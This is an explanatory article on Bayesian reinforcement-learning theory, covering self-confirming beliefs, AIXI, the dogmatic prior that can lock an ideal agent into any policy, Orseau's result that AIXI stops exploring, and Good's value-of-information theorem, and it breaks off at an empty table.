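# Dogmatic priors and self-confirming beliefs: why a Bayesian agent may never test what it fears

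## How a Bayesian agent learns from its own actions

A self-confirming belief leads to actions whose results never contradict it, whether or not it is true. A forager who believes a certain mushroom is poisonous leaves it alone, and so never finds out whether it is edible. Such beliefs can arise wherever a learner also has to choose what to do. Mathematicians find them in ideal learning agents, and economists find them in models of sellers who set their own prices. Game theorists call a stable pattern of play that rests on such beliefs a self-confirming equilibrium. Psychologists study animals and people that keep avoiding something long after it has stopped being harmful.

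Most of the theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts from a set of hypotheses about the world, gives each one a probability (the prior), and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. This procedure has a strong guarantee for a learner that only observes. Much of the guarantee still holds when the learner's own actions determine what it observes, but not the part that would correct a false fear.

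### Two doors

Suppose that an agent opens one of two doors every morning and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The left door gives a reward of 1 on either 80 or 40 per cent of days, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. The right door either gives a reward of 1 every day or leads to a pit, where the agent would be trapped with a reward of 0 for ever. The agent assigns the pit a probability of 0.7 and treats the two doors as unrelated. In fact, the left door gives a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of days, and there is no pit.

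Leike (2016) sets out the standard terms in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A *history* is the record of every action so far and what followed it. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. The agent here considers four environments, one for each way of pairing a left door with a right door. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take after each history, such as "always open the left door" or "open the left door until it has been empty for ten days in a row, then try the right".

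To compare policies, the agent needs to reduce an endless stream of rewards to a single number. A plain sum might grow without limit, so the agent *discounts* later rewards, giving them less weight. In geometric discounting, the most common scheme, a reward k days ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With geometric discounting, this is the expectation of (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. For example, if a door gives a reward of 1 with 80 per cent probability each day and nothing otherwise, opening it every day has value 0.8 for any γ.

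Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. The *effective horizon* is the number of future steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the total discount weight. For ε = 0.05, it is 29 days if γ = 0.9 and 299 days if γ = 0.99. An agent that ignores everything beyond this horizon misjudges a value by at most ε. The horizon is the same at every age under geometric discounting, but it grows with age under some other schemes. If the weight of day t falls as 1/t², for example, the horizon for ε = 0.05 is about 19 times the agent's current age.

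The agent does not know which of the four environments it is in, so it plans with their *mixture*, the average of all four weighted by their probabilities. On the first morning the mixture gives the left door a 0.6 chance of paying. An agent that maximises expected value under its own mixture, including the value of future learning, is *Bayes-optimal*. Opening the right door is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, while staying with the left door is worth at least 0.4, even if it is the stingy kind. Nothing the agent could learn about the left door would make the right one worth trying, so it never opens the right door.

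Suppose the agent chooses the left door for ten days and gets eight rewards and two blanks. Its probabilities then change as follows, where the *posterior weight* of a hypothesis is its probability given the evidence so far.

| Environment | Prior weight | Posterior weight after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Left pays 80%, right is a pit | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Left pays 80%, right pays every day (the truth) | 0.15 | 0.29 |
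| Left pays 40%, right is a pit | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Left pays 40%, right pays every day | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Marcus Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives Bayes' rule one observation at a time. A hypothesis's new weight is its old weight times the probability it assigned to the latest observation, divided by the probability that the weighted mixture of all the hypotheses assigned to that observation. When one hypothesis's weight is divided by another's, the mixture's probability cancels. This leaves the likelihood-ratio rule that posterior odds equal prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses assigned to the evidence.

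Each reward from the left door multiplies the odds of "80 per cent" against "40 per cent" by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each blank multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Eight rewards and two blanks in ten days take the odds from even to 256/9, or about 28 to 1. For "pit" against "no pit", the multiplier is 1 every day because both hypotheses predict the same results from the left door. Those odds therefore stay at 7 to 3 however many days the agent chooses the left door. One reward from the right door would reduce the probability of a pit to zero.

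The agent's habit of choosing the left door also provides no evidence. Its policy picks that door with the same probability under both hypotheses, so this factor cancels along with everything else. The weight of the true environment therefore rises from 0.15 towards 0.30 but can never exceed it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the same cancellation to build their "dogmatic prior", under which an agent follows an arbitrary policy for fear of punishment.

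### What a watcher can count on

A learner that only watches a sequence, without influencing it, is in a much better position. If it gives the truth prior weight w, its total expected error over the infinite future is at most ln(1/w). The error at each step is the relative entropy, which is the expected logarithm of the true probability of the next symbol divided by the predicted probability. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. For w = 0.01, the bound is 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Ray Solomonoff proved this result for sequences of zeros and ones in 1978, and Hutter gives it for any finite alphabet.

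The proof relies only on the true hypothesis's term in the mixture. The mixture's probability for any sequence is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per hypothesis, and one of them is w times the true probability. The mixture's probability is therefore at least w times the true one, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. That logarithm is the sum of the step-by-step logarithms, so their expected total is also at most ln(1/w). The argument holds even if the other hypotheses are absurd or infinite in number, because it only requires their terms to be nonnegative.

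If the sequence involves no chance, the result limits the number of wrong guesses. Whenever the mixture's best guess is wrong, it has given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the true sequence drops by at least half. That probability cannot fall below w. Leike concludes that the mixture makes at most log₂(1/w) wrong guesses, or six when w = 0.01.

The bound holds on average, so an unlucky run can exceed it. A simple argument in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows that the total is at most (1/δ) × ln(1/w) with probability at least 1 − δ. For w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this cap is 92 nats, though the paper also proves a tighter one. The bound also requires the exact mixture. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied predictors whose total error exceeds the mixture's by η bits, averaged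 over the prior. In a world of prior weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w. With η = 0.1 and w = 0.01 that is 10 bits, compared with log₂(1/w) = 6.6 bits for the exact mixture. Their worst case is a predictor that matches the mixture until a history to which the mixture assigns very low probability, and then guesses at random. The extra error is large in a world where that history is certain to occur, but only of order η when averaged over all worlds.

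### When actions choose the data

Once the agent acts, a version of the guarantee still holds along the path it takes. Leike proves that, for any policy and any true environment with positive prior weight, the value that the mixture assigns to the policy converges to the policy's true value, with probability 1, on the histories that the policy produces. This result is called *on-policy convergence*. The policy and the environment together form one random process, so dropping the other hypotheses works as it did for a sequence. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the agent's predictions about the entire future merge with the true probabilities. The values converge too, because a value is an average of something between 0 and 1, and two such averages can differ by no more than the probabilities behind them.

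The agent's estimate of the value of staying at the left door starts at 0.60, reaches 0.79 after the ten days, and converges to the true value of 0.80, as promised. Its estimate for the right door stays at 0.3, though the true value is 1. No theorem applies to that second estimate, since on-policy convergence covers only the actions the agent takes. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, identified this gap when he tried to extend the prediction results to agents. To choose well, an agent needs its predictions to converge for the alternative actions as well as for the one it takes, but the proof covers only the one it takes.

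An agent can lose heavily even when its prediction error is low. In an example from Hutter, one of many possible actions always gives a reward and the rest never do. If the actions are opening 1,024 different doors and the agent starts with an even prior, its total expected prediction error is at most ln(1,024), or 6.9 nats. Yet whatever order the agent tries the doors in, there is a world in which the first 1,023 are empty. Its predictions in that world are good nearly all the time, because it correctly expects almost every door it opens to be empty.

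A Bayes-optimal agent can still experiment. If the two-door agent had given the pit a probability of 0.1, the right door would have had an expected value of 0.9, more than the left door could ever yield, and the agent would have opened it on the first morning. Leike makes the general point that such an agent explores when exploring raises its expected reward under its own mixture, and that in large classes of environments this does not lead it to explore everything. How much it explores depends on the prior, and if it never looks behind a door, its data never correct its prior beliefs about that door.

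### Traps and ergodic environments

The pit is a *trap*, a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which its reward is low whatever it does. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assumes that there are no traps. It usually models environments as Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation (the *state*) contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Such an environment is *ergodic* if, under every policy, the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. A looser condition is that the environment is *weakly communicating*, which means that for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second. Leike points out that video games suit the assumption of no traps, since a player who loses starts again. The assumption may not hold for a robot, which could drive off a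 cliff and be unable to learn from it.

When traps are possible, one action can lose all future reward. Hutter's HeavenHell example is the smallest possible case. It has two environments and two actions, A and B, and the agent's first choice determines all its future rewards. In one environment, choosing A first gives a reward of 1 forever and choosing B first gives 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are reversed. No single policy does well in both, because the agent must choose before it knows which environment it is in. The passive bound still holds, and for an even prior it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After one step the agent knows which environment it is in and predicts perfectly from then on, but it may already be stuck with a reward of 0 forever.

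Hutter reports that a Bayesian agent whose mixture covers only ergodic Markov decision processes does as well on average, in the long run, as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. This result requires every environment the agent considers possible to be ergodic, so it isn't enough for the actual world to have no traps. The two-door world has none, but the agent never opens the right door because its hypotheses include a pit. If the pit were real, the agent would see the same evidence and make the same choice, which would then be correct.

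### Universal priors and AIXI

Considering more than four hypotheses does not guarantee that an agent will escape a bad prior. The broadest prior in this theory is a *universal prior*, which gives positive weight to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. The usual choice gives an environment a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simple environments start out more probable than complicated ones. For an agent that only watches, if the true environment has a 100-bit program, the total expected prediction error is at most about 100 × ln 2 = 69 nats, give or take a constant. *AIXI*, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the idealised agent that maximises expected reward under such a prior. No computer can run it, because the weighted mixture of environments is incomputable, but it serves as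 a theoretical standard. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is still the upper limit of a formal measure of machine intelligence. The length of the shortest program, and therefore the prior, depends on the programming language. For prediction, the choice of language shifts the error bound only by a constant, which may be large. But Leike and Hutter proved that an unlucky choice of language can change what AIXI does for the rest of its life.

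## A prior that makes an ideal agent follow any policy

Let π be any policy that a computer could carry out, however foolish. Leike and Hutter showed how to build a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than some small amount. The prior gives a very large weight to the possibility that any departure from π leads to hell, their word for a reward of 0 forever. They called this the *dogmatic prior*, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to π as its doctrine.

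### Building the punishing environment

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture, written ξ. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that compares each of the agent's actions with the one π would take. As long as they match, ν gives every observation and reward the same probability that ξ does. From the first mismatch onwards, ν produces a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. The comparison is possible only if a program can work out what π would do, so π has to be computable. (ν is no easier to compute than ξ, which a computer can only approximate from below, but Leike and Hutter's class of environments includes everything that a computer can approximate in this way.)

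The new mixture is ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number. If ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ has a weight of 0.05. These add up to 0.55 instead of 1, which the definition of a universal prior permits, and only their ratio of 10 to 1 affects what the agent believes. An environment with weight w in ξ has a weight of at least 0.05w in ξ′, so ξ′ still includes every environment in ξ and is just as universal.

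### Why only π's next action is optimal

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Let V be the value of continuing with π in the ordinary mixture ξ, given the agent's observations so far. Leike and Hutter proved that if V is greater than ε, the next action of π is the only optimal action for an agent with the mixture ξ′.

The proof first shows that the odds of ν against ξ stay at 10 to 1 while the agent follows π. During that time ν copies ξ, so both give the history the same probability. After every step, the posterior weight of ν is therefore 1/(1 + ε) = 10/11, or 0.909, and that of ξ is ε/(1 + ε) = 1/11, or 0.091. The odds of a pit behind the right door stayed at 7 to 3 for the same reason.

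The value of a policy in a mixture of environments is the average of its values in the individual environments, with each value multiplied by that environment's posterior weight.

| | Posterior weight | Value of continuing with π | Value of any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ν | 0.909 | V | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 0.091 | V | at most 1 |
| Agent's mixture ξ′ | | V | at most 0.091 |

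Since V is above 0.1, departing from π is always worse than continuing. This holds even if the agent would learn something useful by departing, because the limit of 1 in the middle row already allows for any benefit from using that knowledge later. After the agent takes π's action, its history is still consistent with π, so the same argument applies at the next step.

In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the result, one commenter makes π the policy of printing "I am stupid" at every step. The agent prints the sentence, sees what it expected, and remains as sure as before that printing anything else would be catastrophic.

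### When the agent breaks out

The theorem requires V to exceed ε, and an agent may deviate from π when it doesn't. V is the agent's own estimate of π's value, but on-policy convergence brings that estimate to the true value. If π really earns 0.3, the estimate settles near 0.3 and the agent keeps following π. If π really earns 0.02, the estimate eventually falls below 0.091. The agent then expects so little from π that a small chance of something better can be worth the near-certainty of hell.

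The value of following π may have to fall well below 0.091 before the agent departs, because 0.091 is only an upper bound on the value of departing. If the best alternative has value 0.5 under ξ, departing is worth 0.5/11, or about 0.045, and the agent follows π until it expects less than that from π. Once the agent departs, a single reward above 0 refutes ν and reduces its weight to zero, leaving the agent with the beliefs of an ordinary AIXI that had followed π until then.

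A smaller ε makes it harder for the agent to escape the prescribed policy. The commenter who described the "I am stupid" agent doubts that withholding rewards would cure it if ε were tiny, since an occasional stray reward, caused by a cosmic ray for instance, might keep V above the threshold.

Leike and Hutter also show that, for any finite number of steps k, ε can be made small enough that the agent follows π for k steps whatever happens to it. After any history, ξ gives π some positive value, because ξ includes environments that agree with that history and then give reward 1 forever. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, so one of them has the lowest value, and ε can be set below it. With γ = 0.9, the first 29 steps hold 95 per cent of the discount weight, so an agent that follows π for 29 steps gets a value within 0.05 of π's own in every environment. If the agent has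 a finite lifetime, k can cover all of it, and every policy is then uniquely optimal under some universal prior. However, the ε this requires may be extremely small, because it must lie below the agent's estimate of π's value after even the worst of these histories.

Finite lifetimes also allow a stranger construction, the *indifference prior*. For a lifetime of m steps with two possible actions, Leike and Hutter use a universal machine that reads m extra random bits before each program. Each bit determines whether the machine flips one of the agent's actions before passing it to the program. All flip patterns have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't change what it expects to see. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what the agent does depends on how it breaks ties.

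### Bad predictions, bad arms, bad loops

Suppose the agent has to guess the next bit of a sequence and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets only every third guess right. It earns 1/3 on average, well above 0.1, so an agent that is dogmatic about π can keep following it, even though tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average.

The agent can follow π even when it has learned to predict the sequence. Suppose the bits are all zeros and π guesses 0, 1, 1, over and over. Each reward reveals what the bit was, so the agent soon expects a zero every time. It still guesses 1 two times out of three, fully expecting to be wrong, because it believes that breaking the pattern would lose it all future reward.

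In a *bandit problem*, the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines ("arms") with unknown odds. A dogmatic prior can keep it on any arm that pays something. With ε = 0.1, an arm that pays on 30 per cent of pulls is enough to keep the agent there once it has learned the odds, even if the next arm pays every time. In a Markov decision process, the agent can repeat any loop with a nonzero expected reward forever.

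The result doesn't depend on AIXI's enormous class of environments. The 2015 proof requires the mixture ξ to belong to the class it averages over, which is not true of many smaller classes. Leike (2016) removed that requirement by giving each environment a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy. The weights now add up to 1, and deviating is worth at most ε.

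The two-door example already has this structure. For the policy "always open the left door", the world with a pit is the punishing twin of the world without one. The original prior gave the pit a probability of 0.7. Leike's recipe with ε = 0.1 moves nine-tenths of the remaining 0.3 to the pit, which raises its probability to 0.97. Opening the right door then has an expected value of 0.03. In a class this small, the resulting prior is just an ordinary strong belief about one door.

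### Intelligence and optimality after the theorem

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. A policy's *Legg-Hutter intelligence* is therefore its value in the mixture ξ. AIXI maximises that value, so it gets the top score by definition if the agent and the measure use the same ξ.

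If AIXI's prior and the intelligence measure use different mixtures, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, a corollary Leike and Hutter titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The lowest possible score belongs to the policy that minimises reward in ξ, the measure's mixture. No computer can run this policy, but a computer can store its actions for the first k steps in a table, and discounting makes the later steps nearly irrelevant. This gives a computable policy with almost the lowest score. A dogmatic prior for that policy makes AIXI imitate it, so AIXI also scores close to the minimum.

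A universal mixture can also be chosen to give a particular AIXI a low Legg-Hutter intelligence score. Suppose that in some environment, this AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Giving this environment a weight of 0.9 and ξ a weight of 0.1 produces a universal mixture in which that AIXI scores at most 0.1 and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.9. Similarly, there is a universal mixture under which "do nothing" has almost the highest possible intelligence. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) uses this dependence on the choice of universal machine to argue that Legg-Hutter intelligence is highly subjective.

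AIXI has another optimality property that seemed not to depend on the prior. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is.

Suppose some rival policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The rival and π must then choose different actions after some shared history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better there than the rival, which contradicts the assumption. The environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even when π is not. It also needs only finitely many internal states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even for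 much smaller classes of environments.

### Two cases in which the threat fails

An agent with a horizon of one step, which cares only about its next reward, does succeed at sequence prediction. In the all-zeros example, V stays near 1/3 when the horizon is longer, because it averages over future rewards. But with a horizon of one step, V is nearly 0 whenever π is about to guess 1. Guessing 0 is then worth more, about 0.09, so the agent guesses 0, and the reward it gets rules out hell.

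The other exception is Hutter's guarantee for agents whose mixture covers only ergodic Markov decision processes. If the agent discounts future rewards, the guarantee also requires its effective horizon to grow without limit over time. In an ergodic process with finitely many states, exploring everything to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps become a vanishing share of it, and the value of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible.

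Leike points out that with a bounded horizon the guarantee fails even for ergodic processes, since a dogmatic prior can again keep the agent on a fixed policy. The punishment no longer has to be eternal. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives only about 0.003 per cent of its weight to rewards more than 100 steps ahead, so an environment that gives no reward for 100 steps after each departure from the policy deters it about as well as eternal punishment would.

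### Orseau's earlier result

The dogmatic prior is designed to make the agent behave badly, but Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI can fail without such a design. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is *weakly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that the gap between the best possible value and the agent's value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) refuted this for every fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, write that the key idea of the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

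Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. *Stay* gives a reward of ½ each time. *Explore*, if chosen at time t, leads into a corridor without rewards, long enough that the value on entering it is at most 1/t. If the agent explored infinitely often, on-policy convergence would require its estimate of its own prospects to fall towards zero at those moments, along with the true value. But the environment has some prior weight, say 0.01, and because it is deterministic, the evidence it produces never reduces that weight. The agent knows that staying would yield ½ there, so it always values its prospects at 0.005 or more, whereas a corridor entered at time 1,000 has a value of at most 0.001. This is a contradiction, so the agent explores only finitely often.

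After the agent explores for the last time, the world can change without the agent noticing. If the environment behaves the same up to that time and then starts rewarding exploration with 1, the agent keeps collecting ½ forever, ½ less than it could get. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. It is weaker than dogmatism in one respect, since the agent may explore for a long time before it settles, but it holds for every prior on this class. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives positive prior probability. Orseau's theorem shows that this is false for the class of all computable environments.

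The problem is the data the agent collects, which Bayes' rule handles correctly. Leike notes that when another policy explores enough, a Bayesian agent that learns from the resulting history becomes asymptotically optimal on that history.

### Are such priors unnatural?

Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion object that nobody would choose the dogmatic prior. One suggests that picking an ordinary programming language such as C++, "without adding any specific weirdness", should avoid the problem, but admits to having no proof.

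This is partly right. On a machine without special shortcuts, a program for ν has to contain a program for π and a rule for the punishment. If those take 20 bits more than ξ does, ν gets roughly a millionth of ξ's weight instead of ten times as much, and this particular threat hardly affects the agent. But it is hard to say what counts as a special shortcut.

One proposal is to measure how hard it is for two universal machines to imitate each other. A *compiler* is the extra code that lets one machine run programs written for another. If a strange machine needed a long compiler in either direction, a limit on compiler length would exclude it. Leike and Hutter worked out upper bounds on these lengths for their own bad machines, and Leike later added a third.

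| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on the reference machine | Bits to run the reference machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | descriptions of the reference machine, π and ε, plus a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Indifference | descriptions of the reference machine and the lifetime m, plus a constant | m |
| Gödel | descriptions of the reference machine and the axioms of arithmetic, plus a constant | 0 |

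The right-hand entry for the dogmatic prior is 4 bits for ε = 0.1 and only 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Seven extra bits divide the weight of the truth by 2⁷ = 128. This is almost harmless for a predictor, which makes at most seven more wrong guesses about a deterministic sequence, but it can decide whether an agent ever runs an experiment. The left-hand entry depends on how complicated π is, so a limit on compiler length would exclude dogmatism about elaborate policies, but probably not about "do nothing", which has a very short program.

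The Gödel prior would pass the right-hand test perfectly. It concerns AIXI*tl*, a computable approximation to AIXI that runs a program only if it can prove the program's estimate of its own value. While running any program, Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and it would output an impossibly high estimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like the reference machine. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can never verify any program and runs none.

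Leike and Hutter think their bad machines should count as unnatural. But they recognize that the compiler test doesn't settle this, because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tried to do without a reference machine. It starts with a string s of a million random bits. A reasonable machine gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A perverse machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0, and otherwise drops a leading 1 and runs the rest as the reasonable machine would. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above one half. It takes a compiler of only one bit to make the perverse machine imitate the reasonable one, but a compiler that makes the reasonable machine imitate the perverse one has to contain all of s.

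Müller proposed letting all universal machines simulate one another at random. A machine that has read a bit behaves from then on as a possibly different machine, so feeding in random bits produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a stable value in the long run, machines that are hard to simulate would have small shares, and the shares would measure how natural each machine is without favouring anyone's choice of machine.

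Stable proportions do not exist for the full set of universal machines. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines, which he compares to a computer virus. Each machine imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1, so the walk can move up the chain and never return. He also argues that every other attempt to find a natural measure will fail, because any computable relabelling of the output strings turns one candidate into another equally good one. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable proportions, but the same relabelling prevents any one set from being *the* natural one.

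Averaging over universal machines still leaves a choice to make. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) puts a prior over all of these machines and updates it on a dataset, so the data can shift weight between machines, which is useful for prediction. But Young proves that the resulting predictors form exactly the same class as the ordinary universal ones. The average is therefore another universal prior, and someone has to pick its weights.

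### What later work makes of the result

The choice of universal machine is less of a problem for theories of prediction. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on an obvious common machine, a "Schelling point", after which the specific choice matters little to its bounds. Neither approach helps much with agents. Hardly anything about AIXI's behaviour holds for every universal machine, and agreeing on a machine fixes the constants in an error bound but doesn't show that an agent with that machine would explore.

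*Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that there is no universal prior in the sense its advocates wanted. On that view, every prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and the dogmatic prior is an extreme example.

AIXI is still a theoretical standard, but in a more modest sense. *From AGI to ASI* claims only that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. That is also true of the dogmatic AIXI, so the claim guarantees little to anyone with a different prior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that if designers choose an agent's prior, the prior is part of the algorithm, and it makes little sense to evaluate the agent relative to it. The paper evaluates policies by the designer's uncertainty instead. By that standard, a designer who thinks hell unlikely can call the dogmatic AIXI a bad agent, even though it acts optimally under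 its own prior.

One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. Leike proved in 2016 that this is asymptotically optimal. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead uses the agent's fear to keep it away from unfamiliar situations, where its generalisations are most likely to fail. This fear persists because an agent with a sufficiently broad prior can never rule out that some event it has not yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on. The agent leaves exploration to a mentor, whose share of the agent's time shrinks towards zero.

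## When a test may be ruinous: the value of information

A dogmatic agent passes up an experiment that could refute its fear in a single step. This can be rational when the experiment itself is dangerous. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, and often raises it, if it can be gathered without harm or expense. Opening a door that may lead to a pit doesn't meet that condition. Whether the agent should open it depends on how likely the pit is, how bad it would be, and whether there is a safer way to find out.

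### Good's theorem

Good's three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces several earlier answers. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved a version in a two-page manuscript that was not published until 1990.

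Suppose an agent again has two doors. It is sure that the left door gives a reward of 1 on 60 per cent of days, so staying with that door is worth 0.60. The right door either gives the same reward on 70 per cent of days or leads to a pit, where the reward is 0 forever. The agent assigns the pit a probability of 0.15. Before it chooses, it can ask a guide who knows the truth and charges nothing.

If the agent doesn't ask, the right door is worth 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, so the agent stays with the left door. If it does ask, it can choose the better door in each case. The table weights each value by the probability of its case.

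| | Pit (0.15) | No pit (0.85) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.090 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| Right door | 0 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Better door in each case | 0.090 | 0.595 | 0.685 |

The guide's answer is therefore worth 0.685 − 0.600 = 0.085.

Good's proof makes the same comparison for any number of actions and answers. Let f(j, k) be the contribution of action j when the answer is k, like the entries in the first two rows. An agent that chooses without asking must pick one row, and the best total it can get is max_j Σ_k f(j, k). An agent that asks first can pick the best entry in each column, for a total of Σ_k max_j f(j, k). This total can't be smaller, because the best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry in the row the first agent picks. It is strictly larger if, for some answer with positive probability, another row has a larger entry than the one the first agent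 picks. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) summarizes the result as the average of the maximums being at least as high as the maximum average.

The theorem concerns expectations, so true evidence can still lead to a worse result. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you would stay in. If you learn that it isn't raining, that average rises to 10 and you go out, but if it is windy you get 6 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees only that, before you learn anything, the expected gains from learning outweigh the expected losses.

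Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, reached the result by plotting the value of the agent's best choice against its probability for the unknown proposition. The curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. Evidence replaces the present probability with a gamble between a higher one and a lower one, and the value of that gamble lies on the line. For the two doors, the curve falls from 0.70 when a pit is impossible to 0.60 when its probability is 1/7, and stays flat after that. When the probability is 0.15, the line between the curve's ends is at 0.685 and the curve is at 0.60. The gap of 0.085 is again the value of the guide's answer.

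Besides free evidence, the theorem requires other conditions, which Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason to avoid an experiment because he expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The experiment must also leave the world unchanged, with the same options still open. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check, so it is already spent when he needs it.

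### When the test is the feared action

Without a guide, the agent can find out about the pit only by opening the right door. If there is a pit, the agent can't go back to the left door, so the knowledge is useless. The test is worth 0.595, which is 0.005 less than staying. By its own probabilities, the agent is right to refuse the test, even though the guide's answer would be worth 0.085 to it.

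The risky test is worth less than a free answer because, if there is a pit, the agent loses the left door when it would need it. The expected loss is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. Pettigrew notes that the standard framework can subtract the loss from gathering evidence even when that loss differs from one possible world to another. The risky test can therefore be treated as a free answer with a loss of 0.60 if there is a pit and no loss otherwise, which gives it a value of 0.085 − 0.09 = −0.005.

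To find the general rule, let s be the value of the safe option, u the value of the alternative if the threat is false, and p the probability that it is true. If the disaster can be worse than getting nothing, let its value be −L. The test has an expected value of (1 − p)u − pL. This is greater than s exactly when

p < (u − s)/(u + L).

In the example the limit is 0.10/0.70 = 1/7, or 14.3 per cent, just below the agent's 15 per cent. Put in terms of odds, the agent should test only if p/(1 − p), the odds of a pit, is less than (u − s)/(s + L), the possible gain divided by the possible loss. Here the gain is 0.10 and the loss is 0.60, so the odds must be below 1 to 6.

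The limit depends on how much better the alternative could be. If the left door paid on only 30 per cent of days, the limit would be 0.40/0.70, or 57 per cent, and the same agent would open the right door. An agent that is already doing fairly well can therefore keep a mild fear that an agent doing badly would test.

### Worse disasters and longer ones

Raising L lowers the limit quickly. If the pit is as far below zero as the best possible reward is above it (L = 1), the agent should test only if the probability of a pit is below 5.9 per cent. For L = 10 the limit is 0.9 per cent, and for L = 100 it is about 0.1 per cent. If the agent treats the pit as infinitely bad, it should test only if the probability of a pit is zero.

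Rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1 makes no difference. With L = 10, the pit becomes 0, the left door about 0.964 and the right door about 0.973. The limit is still 0.9 per cent, because the possible gain is now tiny compared with what the agent already has.

Patience has no effect on the limit if the pit is permanent, since the agent would either gain 0.10 a day forever or lose 0.60 a day forever. Patience matters a great deal if the agent can climb out. Suppose climbing out takes n days without reward, after which the agent returns to the left door. The pit is then worth γⁿs instead of 0, and the limit becomes (u − s)/(u − γⁿs).

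| Time in the pit | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
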